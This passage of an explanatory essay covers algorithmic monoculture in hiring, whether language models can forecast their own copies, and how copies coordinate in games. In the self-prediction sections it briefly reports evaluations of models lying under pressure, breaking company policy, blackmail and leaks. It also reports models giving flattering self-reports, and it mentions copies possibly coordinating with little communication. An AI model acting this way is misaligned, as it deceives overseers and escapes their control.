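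Monoculture also removes the advantage of applying widely. Each extra application gives an applicant another chance when firms' errors are independent, but not when every firm sees the same score. Removing this advantage may be fairer to people who cannot afford many applications. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications through one common system were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

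### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound how much employers can lose. (This is Robert Kleinberg, and the 2021 theorem is Jon Kleinberg's.) The price of anarchy is the highest total value the firms could achieve together, divided by their total in the worst Nash equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, so firms that choose their rankings selfishly get at least half the total value they could have had.

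The proof compares the firms' hires in an equilibrium with their hires in the best possible arrangement. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, the person it hires in the best arrangement is either still available or already hired by an earlier firm. If the people already hired account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the equilibrium has at least half that value because it includes them. Otherwise, the people still available account for more than half. Each firm could then switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement and expect to do at least as well as hiring its available person. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the firms' hires must already be worth more than half of the best total.

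The switching step assumes stochastic consistency, which means that for any two candidates, and any placement of everyone else, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind. Most standard models of ranking satisfy this, but a biased algorithm may not. If the right order need only be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

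A bound smaller than 2 would not hold in general. Suppose one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and a huge number of others are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another puts both good candidates among the top places, in random order, so the firms hire both if they all use it. With many firms, all of them using the first ranking is an equilibrium, and they then hire the best candidate but almost certainly miss the other good one.

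Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos call their answer reassuring, while Peng and Garg describe how much better polyculture can be. The difference comes mainly from what firms may do. Peng and Garg assume that every firm uses the same algorithm and compare this with complete independence. Kleinberg and colleagues let firms choose, and a firm that could find much better people with its own information would use that information. The 2021 theorem also lets firms choose, but it shows only that some loss can occur, and a loss of half a percent is enough to show that.

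The bound is less reassuring in practice if firms have few independent rankings to turn to. Losing half the value would seriously harm most employers, though the known examples of losses that large are artificial. The bound compares the equilibrium with the best use of existing rankings, so if nobody offers an independent one, firms can come close to that best and still hire poorly. Rival language models share many errors, so a firm that switches from one to another may gain less independence than these models of hiring assume.

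### The argument from exclusion

Even if employers lose little, a shared algorithm may wrong the people it rejects. The best-known argument for this comes from Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. With an addition from Creel's later work, it runs roughly as follows:

1. One arbitrary rejection does not by itself wrong the person who receives it.
2. Human deciders have different standards, some of them arbitrary, so a person whom one employer rejects for a bad reason may do well with the next.
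3. If employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, the same bad reason can count against the same person everywhere.
4. Being shut out of much of the job market is a serious harm, and a system that does this to people for bad reasons wrongs them if a cheap alternative exists.

The argument starts from the claim, also stressed in the conference version of *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone. An employer who dislikes a typeface treats applicants arbitrarily, but they can apply elsewhere. The objection is therefore to arbitrary decisions made at scale, and it applies even to algorithms that are no more arbitrary than the people they replace. The point that an alternative would burden firms little comes from Creel's later work, as Hedden and Raghavan describe it. She draws on contractualism, a theory on which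 a system is wrong if those subject to it could reasonably reject it. She would prefer firms to add some randomness to their screening.

Whether sharing really makes the same people fail everywhere is an empirical question. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it:

Outcome homogenization = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) / (product of the decision-makers' failure rates)

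Suppose three lenders each refuse 20 percent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would refuse 0.8 percent of applicants. The measure divides the share of applicants all three actually refuse by this expected share. If all three refuse 4 percent, the measure is 5. If they use identical algorithms, they all refuse the same 20 percent, and the measure is 25. Dividing by the expected share is meant to separate a tendency to refuse the same people from a tendency to refuse people in general.

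The researchers first tested shared training data. In one experiment, they trained models on either the same people or separate samples from US census data to predict three things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Across several datasets, shared samples generally led to more joint failures, with some exceptions. The models' error rates were nearly identical, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the pattern was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that only compares groups could miss it.

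Shared models gave more mixed results. The team built image classifiers either from scratch or on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. Contrary to their hypothesis, the classifiers built from scratch failed together most. They suspect that these classifiers all picked up quirks of one small dataset, and that CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid this. Among classifiers that shared a pretrained model, those that left its weights unchanged failed together more than those that retrained all its weights. Firms that adapt a language model only by writing prompts also leave its weights unchanged, so their systems may be more prone to failing together.

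### Evidence from real job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of one vendor's screening decisions across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, asked applicants to play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then either recommended an applicant or did not. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42 percent of applicants, whom employers probably rejected without a closer look.

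Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10 percent from all four. As a rough comparison, if the four decisions were independent and each had a 42 percent rejection rate, about 3 percent of people would be rejected from all four. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. This figure appears in the study's abstract, but it represents only about 21 people, because 84 percent of applicants sent only one application and 522 sent exactly ten. The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger, since rejections clustered more than independence predicts at every number of applications.

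It is less clear how much of the clustering comes from monoculture. Independent employers will also tend to reject the same people if some applicants are weaker than others. In the example with CVs and letters, suppose the two firms read different signals and both set their cutoff at 0.5. Each rejects half the applicants, so the independence baseline for rejection by both firms is 25 percent. The actual rate is 29 percent, although the firms' errors are unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about homogenization.

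They try to show that the baseline is reasonable with data from an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection occurred about as often in that experiment as independence predicts. But the economists designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make independent employers agree. The comparison therefore cannot rule out such differences as the cause of the repeated rejection in the pymetrics data.

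It also matters why employers' decisions are alike. Different employers shared 42 models, but few people applied to positions at different employers that used the same model. More often, applications were linked by a shared input, the applicant's own record. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would carry the result into every application for most of a year, even if every employer used a different model. Letting people replay the games might help them more than giving employers more varied models.

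The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. In a simulation where applicants chose only among positions linked to their own by shared applicants, they had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent. If rejections had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

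The study also found racial disparities that did not show up in the vendor's overall figures. US regulators look for adverse impact, which generally means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. No group fell below four-fifths when all positions were combined. But 11 percent of individual positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5 and 15 percent. One employer's biased model could cause such a disparity without any monoculture, but averaging across a vendor's clients can hide it.

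### The defense of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument from exclusion, mainly because a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. Suppose 90 firms hire one person each, in turn, from a shared ranking of 100 candidates. Each firm takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and ten people end up without a job, just as they would if each firm used a different ranking. Monoculture appears to exclude more people only if we assume that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which would mean that using different algorithms creates extra jobs.

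Creel might answer that more people at least get a human to look at their application. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is worth much to someone who still doesn't get the job. They also argue that people who fail the screening did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began. The pymetrics records can't settle this dispute because they show whom the models recommended, not whom employers hired.

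A shared algorithm might still be more likely to shut out a whole social group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than 90 different algorithms all are. Hedden and Raghavan reply that under polyculture, people can end up jobless without any algorithm ranking them low. If 90 firms have 90 different favorites, someone they all rank second gets no job. Which system is riskier depends on the algorithms available. If each has an extreme bias against some group, sharing one guarantees that some group loses out. If none has such a bias, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out entirely, which polyculture does not guarantee. Hedden and Raghavan add that a bias in one shared algorithm may be easier to find and fix.

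Another version of the objection is that one fixed ranking makes a candidate's chance of a job either 0 or 1, while many rankings give most people some chance. Hedden and Raghavan answer that shared algorithms can include randomness, and that candidates with different merits may not be owed a lottery. Even if fairness requires chances in proportion to merit, a fixed ranking can come closer to that than a coin toss. If two people should have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving them 1 and 0 is closer than giving them 0.5 each.

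Finally, monoculture might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B jobless. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is jobless again. This example shows that repeated joblessness is possible under polyculture, but not that it is as common as under monoculture. They argue more convincingly that an accurate system will keep rejecting the same people as long as they remain the weakest candidates.

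These replies rebut the claim that monoculture leaves more people without jobs. They are weaker against Creel and Hellman's complaint about exclusion for bad reasons. In the example with CVs and letters, half of all applicants are jobless whichever signals the firms use, but more people are excluded by mistake when the firms share a signal. A shared signal leaves 31 percent of high-productivity applicants jobless, compared with 27 percent for two signals and 19 percent for ten.

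The main reply also works only when the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to college admissions and, roughly, to lending, but concede that it fails for film awards, because every jury can honor the same actor. It also fails for more serious decisions, such as when banks close accounts that an algorithm flags as suspicious. The banks have no quota to fill, so if they share the algorithm, a customer it wrongly flags may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gets an account as a result.

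Another objection is that a single algorithm gives applicants too little control, because they cannot learn from a rejection and do better elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would respond to new skills and qualifications, and that repeated attempts favor people with time and money. The opposite objection is that a single algorithm gives applicants too much incentive to game it by raising their scores without becoming better candidates. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a simple monoculture may have this problem, but note that applicants can also game one firm's algorithm under polyculture. Averaging the scores of many algorithms would make gaming less effective, since a trick that works on one of them would barely change the average.

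Hedden and Raghavan use the same idea, which they call ensembling, to answer the finding that polyculture hires better people. A shared algorithm can use all the information that separate algorithms would have used. In the CV example, if both firms use the average of the two signals, 76 percent of the people they hire have high productivity, compared with 73 percent when each firm reads one signal. With ten signals, the figures are 94 and 81 percent. The order was the same in their own simulations, with 1,000 candidates and varying numbers of firms. The shared average did best, polyculture came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm was last.

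So the harm comes from using too little information, which sharing an algorithm can cause. Hedden and Raghavan admit that ensembling may be impractical, since someone must collect the separate assessments. An ensemble also needs members that draw on different information, so averaging many copies of one model that read the same file would help little, as the experiment with Fermi problems suggests.

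Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it explores too little. Suppose people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn that it is better. When separate groups see only their own results, at least one group is more likely to keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over enough time, the separate groups' combined results are more likely to identify the better option. Hiring forces some exploration, because firms cannot all employ the same person. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, polyculture performed better than an ordinary shared algorithm. An ensemble that combined everyone's initial information chose much better people than polyculture did,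 and was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were.

This objection applies more to a hiring platform that learns from all its users than to copies of a language model. The platform may stop showing a candidate after a few recruiters scroll past her. Copies with fixed weights do not learn from one another's hires unless someone passes the results on, so one firm's bad luck with a candidate need not affect the others. But the copies share the same initial assessments, so if the model underrates a type of candidate, every firm that relies on it may fail to try such people, and none will collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

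## Whether a model can predict its own copies

Copies of a model start from the same assessments, so each copy might be able to forecast the others by asking what it would do itself. A world full of copies would then be unusually predictable to the model they run on. This argument has four premises:

1. All copies compute the same function, which turns the text in a context into probabilities for what comes next.
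2. The model can tell what it would do in a given situation.
3. It knows, or can guess, what the other copies have in their contexts.
4. It uses its forecast about itself as a forecast about them.

### Running a copy or asking it

Copies compute the same function, apart from the rounding effects that Thinking Machines described. But that function outputs a set of probabilities, which limits how well anyone can predict what a single copy will do. If the box-buying model picks North 60 percent of the time on a given prompt, no method can predict one copy's choice correctly more than 60 percent of the time.

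A copy that predicts another copy's choice by making the choice itself will be right only 52 percent of the time. Each copy picks North 60 percent of the time, so the two match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. To be right 60 percent of the time, the copy has to predict the supplier the model picks more often, even when its own choice is different. It could identify that supplier by running a hundred copies on the same prompt and counting their choices.

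Anyone who can rent the model can do the same, including North's sales manager, so this method gives the model no advantage over outsiders. Self-prediction would be most useful where running copies is impractical. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that tests of long tasks involving tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure. It would be much cheaper to describe the task to the model and ask what it would do.

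Asking a model what its copies would do gives it a different prompt from the task itself, so its answer may not match what the copies actually do. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, whatever the subject. It sometimes did, and more often on some subjects than others.

### How well models forecast themselves

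Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behavior, but other people have to look for signs. If a model had this kind of access to its own tendencies, it could predict its copies better than an outsider with the same records.

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from a 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned (further trained) a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behavior. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model predicted it, which suggests that the first model used information its behavior did not reveal.

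Critics answered that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that every model is most similar to itself. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found no further advantage for self-prediction after accounting for similarity. This is a serious objection to the claim that models introspect, but it matters little for predicting copies. A model's copy is as similar to it as possible, so the forecaster should have the advantage whether it comes from introspection or similarity. However, the forecaster in Binder's experiment saw the situation it was predicting, so the experiment tested self-knowledge but not whether a model can guess what its copies are seeing.

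Blandfort and Pawar ran a broader test on 12 models from six developers. Nine evaluations covered behavior such as giving way to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policy while acting as its agent. For each situation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way over several runs and asked the model to predict that rate. Each run is a copy in the sense used here, so one copy was predicting how a group of copies would behave.

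They scored the forecasts by correlation, where 1 means the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones and 0 means the two are unrelated. The table shows the average scores.

| What the forecaster saw | Model asked about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's own record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model reading the same record |
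| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.35, average of other models' answers about themselves |

More information improved predictions, but a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. When the models had seen the exact questions, their answers correlated with their own behavior at 0.27 and with other models' behavior at 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but know little about their own particular habits.

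A model can show self-knowledge only if it differs from other models. When the evaluation measured ability, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model, because the same subjects are hard for most models. For agents following company policies, the share was as high as 97 percent, so these tasks gave models much more room to show self-knowledge. Forecasts were still poor, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, but the forecasters saw only the opening of each task, and the rest of a long interaction would be hard for anyone to predict.

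The best forecast used the average behavior of the other models, with no input from the model being predicted. Its correlation was 0.53, but it fell to −0.09 on one of the two policy evaluations, where models differ most. Copies were therefore fairly predictable overall, though other models' behavior predicted them better than the model's self-description did.

Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior, though on some measures they were better at predicting AI behavior in general. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the self-reports of models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The self-reports were also flattering, with models giving rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. A firm that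 wants to know how its copies will behave should therefore ask the model about AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder's approach by fine-tuning four models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to predict the kind of behavior in the records, but the training changed that behavior, so each model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before. This is less of a problem for predicting copies, because a firm could fine-tune one copy as a forecaster and leave the others alone. The forecaster's outdated self-description would then fit the unchanged copies. The forecaster would need training on each kind of behavior, though, since the gains did not carry over broadly from one to another.

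### Access to a session and knowledge in the weights

Some self-knowledge concerns only one session and would not help a model predict its copies. For example, a model can often identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports Song and colleagues' finding that models judge their own temperature no better than they judge other models'. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains that the clues are in the text. A model asked for a factual sentence tends to report a low temperature, and another model that sees the request and the sentence can guess equally well. Even if a model had real access to its own temperature, that would not help it predict a copy running at a different one.

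Knowledge stored in the weights is more useful, because every copy has it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to have random preferences, then asked them how much each consideration counted in their choices. The models could not have guessed the answers from common sense, and reports from models without the fine-tuning were almost unrelated to the correct answers. The models also made their choices and gave their reports in separate sessions, so they could not infer their preferences from what they had just chosen.

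The fine-tuning in this experiment may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they then recalled without observing how they decide. That would count against introspection, but a recalled fact is just as good for predicting copies, provided it is correct. The design in effect tests one copy's reports about another. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) similarly uses arbitrary preferences to separate self-knowledge from general knowledge, and argues that models have privileged access to these preferences.

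A model's explanation of its own decision may also help a firm predict what other copies will do, at least in similar cases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models from other families predicted a model's behavior better when given its own explanations than when given explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but the result also held for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering.

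Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models in a related skill, predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated a random-number function's range in 26 of 30 runs. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. Training on thousands of such experiments made models much better at predicting which changes would matter, including for new kinds of prompts. The researchers do not claim that the models introspected, so the result is not evidence of privileged access. A firm might still use a copy with this training to anticipate how a prompt change would affect the others.

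The results for and against self-knowledge concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to. Binder's models predicted a property of their answer to one prompt. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many prompts, and they suggest a reason why this is harder. The computation that produces an answer contains information about that answer, which a model can be trained to report, but no single computation contains information about how often the model gives in to users across a whole subject. A copy may therefore be able to predict how another copy will respond to a particular quote from a supplier, but have little idea how often copies overpay.

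### When contexts differ

Even perfect self-knowledge may not help a model predict its copies if it does not know what they have read. Suppose the box-buying model picks North 95 percent of the time if North's quote mentions a safety certificate, and 5 percent of the time otherwise. North includes the certificate in half of its quotes. A copy that knows all this and can see the quote North sent to a firm will forecast that firm's choice correctly 95 percent of the time. Without seeing the quote, it will be correct only 50 percent of the time.

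Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that small differences in input can matter a great deal. They wrote new scenarios from the same descriptions as the original evaluations, ran each model on them, and used its behavior, rather than its description of itself, as the forecast. The correlation with its behavior on the original questions was only 0.14, although it was 0.56 for an evaluation that covers blackmail and leaks by agents. Some of the new scenarios may have been poor imitations, but showing the scenario writer the original questions did not improve the results.

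A forecast for the whole group needs less information. If firms' quotes vary independently, a copy could run the model on a random sample of 100 quotes and estimate North's share of orders to within about 10 percentage points, but it could not identify which firms will choose North. The estimate would fail if something outside the sample affected every firm at once, as the common identifiers did in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment.

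### Whether copies make the world smaller

The big-world hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, gives a general reason to doubt that agents can predict the world around them. It holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Such an agent can't store a complete model of its world and must rely on approximations. The agent must update these continuously, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sequoia Capital's page about an interview with the two.

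*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same underlying description of reality as they grow. If that is right, a large enough model might handle new situations without further learning. Convergence would also make different models more alike, so a model would have some of the same insight into its rivals that it has into its copies.

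Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The World Is Bigger!* that making an agent larger cannot entirely remove the problem. They represent an agent as a computation inside a larger one, much as a pattern can act as a small computer within Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. The agent occupies a finite part of the grid, so the environment has more capacity than the agent, however large it becomes. The size of the agent's internal state limits what it can do. In their theory, the agent can use its capacity to behave in more complex ways or to make its future behavior more predictable from its past experience, but using more for one leaves less for the other.

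Being part of the world also makes it hard for an agent to model itself. If it stored a complete model of itself, that model would have to contain another complete model, and so on without end. A language model can avoid storing this series because another copy of its weights is a complete model of how it responds to text. But running that copy takes as long as making the decision, and if each copy simulates the others before deciding, none of them ever finishes.

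A group of copies takes much less data to describe than a group of unrelated models. Suppose each model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total, and each agent's context is one megabyte of text. A thousand agents, each running an unrelated model, would need 200 terabytes for their weights. A thousand copies of one model would need 200 gigabytes for the weights they share and one gigabyte for their contexts. Each copy already runs on those weights, so it has the means to work out how any other copy would respond to a given text. It keeps this ability when the developer releases a new version and everyone switches to it, because the copy making the prediction changes along with the others, whereas an outsider's records go out of date.

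The remaining gigabyte, the text in the thousand copies' contexts, is hard to account for because it is a thousand times as much text as the forecaster has in its own context, most of it is private, and it changes with every message the copies receive. Processing all of it would take about as much computing as the copies themselves use. Sharing weights also doesn't make the customers, suppliers and weather that the copies respond to any easier to predict. Shared weights therefore remove most of the uncertainty about how the copies respond to a given input, but not the uncertainty about which inputs they receive.

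### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In some situations copies also receive the same inputs, which raises the question of how a copy should act on its forecast. The standard example is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself and knows that its opponent is a copy. Each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

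| | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is always better by 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that this reasoning is wrong for players who know that they think alike. He called such players superrational. They realize that whatever conclusion one of them reaches, the others will reach too, so each should choose what would be best if everyone chose it. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect

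2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*

This is highest when *p* is 1, so superrational players cooperate.

Two theories of rational choice disagree about whether this is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Let *q* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An evidential reasoner expects 2*q* from cooperating and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q* from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* is above 3/4. A causal reasoner assigns a probability *r* to the copy cooperating, which its own choice cannot affect. It expects 2*r* from cooperating and 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* from defecting, so it defects whatever *r* is.

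Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it considers acting differently, not about how alike the players are. A causal reasoner can be certain that its copy will make the same choice, and therefore expect both to defect. The causal theorist argues that the agent cannot affect its copy's choice, so it would be a mistake to pass up a certain gain of 1. The evidential theorist replies that agents who reason this way can foresee that they will get 1 each, while cooperators get 2.

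For language models that choose at random, the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy also depends on how much the agent knows about itself, and better self-prediction can remove that argument. Suppose an agent thinks that its weights make it cooperate either 95 percent or 5 percent of the time, and considers the two rates equally likely. Its choice then matches the copy's with probability 0.905, so it is good evidence about what the copy does, and evidential reasoning favors cooperation. But if the agent already knows that the rate is 95 percent, and the copies' random draws are independent, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the copy's. The copy cooperates with probability 0.95 either way, so the agent expects 2.9 from defecting and 1.9 from cooperating, and defecting is better under both theories.

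### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a mathematical theory of agents that are uncertain about themselves in this way. Their theory treats an agent as part of the world it predicts, whereas most theories of learning treat the two as separate. The agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies how the agent behaves and how everything else does, including other agents. It assigns each universe a probability and updates these probabilities on its own actions as well as its observations. An action can therefore be evidence about other agents even when it does not affect them.

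They measure how closely an agent connects its own behavior with everyone else's. If π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), ν is its environment, including the other agents, and *w* is the probability that the agent assigns in advance, the degree of functional similarity in a universe is

S = log [ *w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) *w*(ν)) ]

The average of S over all universes is the mutual information between π and ν, which measures how much the agent would learn about one from the other. Suppose an agent thinks that it and its opponent are each equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. If it is sure that the opponent is a copy, the mutual information is 1 bit, because learning its own type would reveal the opponent's. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the opponent is a copy, and otherwise treats the two types as independent, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If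 it thinks the two types are unrelated, the mutual information is 0.

Functional similarity describes an agent's beliefs, not the code it runs. Exact copies can have a functional similarity of 0 if neither allows for the possibility that the other is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents behave just like those in the standard theory, so they approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. Copies may therefore fail to meet the last premise of the predictability argument, which is that the model applies its self-prediction to its copies.

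Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two identical agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. At the start, each thinks that there is a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other has a policy drawn at random. With the payoffs above, cooperating is better once the agent thinks it more likely than not that it faces a copy. The agents defect at first, but because they always make the same move, each round gives them more reason to think that they are copies. Let *m* be the share of random policies that would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is then

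α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

Suppose α is 0.1 and half of the random policies still defecting would stop in each round. After three rounds *m* is 1/8 and the probability of a copy is 0.47, so the agents defect again. After four rounds it is 0.64, and they cooperate from then on. But some random policies never stop defecting, so *m* cannot fall below their share. If α is too low compared with that share, two identical agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, with a description about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents.

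The agents' predictions become accurate if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give the actual universe some probability above zero. This condition is hard to meet because the actual universe includes the agent and its opponent. If the first agent adds the second one's policy to the possibilities it considers, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add that new policy, which may change its own best policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a set of possibilities can include the agents that reason with it, provided that all the agents use the same idealized predictor, whose outputs already account for their predictions of one another.

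When the condition holds, the agents' play approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about what its own actions reveal about others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also agree on how the others would behave if one of them acted differently. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

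A belief may be false even if no observation contradicts it. Two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. The theory also allows an agent to believe that departing from its routine in any way would be a sign that it lives in a bad universe. Such an agent never departs from the routine, so it never discovers its mistake. Copies that share this false belief could predict one another perfectly and still all be stuck in a poor routine, because none of them would produce evidence against it.

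The theory is far from describing language models. Its ideal agents are impossible to compute, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to violate the grain-of-truth condition. Language models also learn by a different process, and it is not known whether that process gives similar results. Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless suggest that agents built on the same model might coordinate with very little communication. Their results are strongest for repeated games in which every agent sees every move, so copies see the same history. For agents with private observations, such as purchasing agents that each see only one firm's files, they prove convergence only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which agents can keep false beliefs about the rewards of actions they haven't tried.

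## Games in which copies must match and games in which they must differ

Agents that work for different firms often have to choose without talking to one another or learning from earlier rounds. Researchers have tested copies of a model under these conditions in simple games. The copies match one another much more often than people do, which helps them in games where they must match and hurts them in games where they must differ.

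### The arithmetic of matching and differing

Suppose two copies with identical contexts choose among *n* options, and each independently picks option *i* with probability *pᵢ*. Their agreement rate is the probability that both pick the first option, plus the probability that both pick the second, and so on:

Agreement rate = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *pₙ*²

If the model is deterministic, one of these probabilities is 1 and the others are 0, so the agreement rate is 1. Such copies always succeed in a coordination game and always fail in an anti-coordination game. If each copy instead picks every option with probability 1/*n*, they agree with probability *n* × (1/*n*)² = 1/*n* and differ with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. Copies with the same input cannot differ more often than this, because

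*p*₁² + … + *pₙ*² − 1/*n* = (*p*₁ − 1/*n*)² + … + (*pₙ* − 1/*n*)²

and a sum of squares is never negative. Copies that randomize perfectly differ 92 percent of the time with 12 options and 99 percent of the time with 100.

Ballestero and colleagues point out that a player who picks uniformly at random from *n* options will differ from the other player with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* and match with probability 1/*n*, whatever the other player does. Differing is therefore easier than matching for strangers with many options, but it is impossible for deterministic copies.

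The limit does not apply if each copy has its own number or role. Roles also help people to differ. In the game Hawk-Dove, two players contest a prize. An aggressive player (a hawk) takes it from a passive one (a dove), but two hawks fight and both do badly. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, had people play this game continuously in two-minute periods. When all the players belonged to one group, play settled close to the equilibrium in which everyone mixes the two actions at the same rate. When the researchers divided the same people into two groups that played only against each other, play moved toward an equilibrium with one group as hawks and the other as doves, which was very unequal but avoided fights.

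### How models compare with people

Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a color or a positive number. Some people only had to give a valid answer, some could earn a $1 bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and the rest could earn it by giving a different answer. Each model answered every question 50 times under each of these three conditions, for a total of 28,800 answers. The models had no memory of their other answers. The table shows average agreement rates.

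| | No incentive | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Copies of one model matched each other more than twice as often as people did in games that rewarded matching. In games that rewarded differing, the copies failed to differ 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

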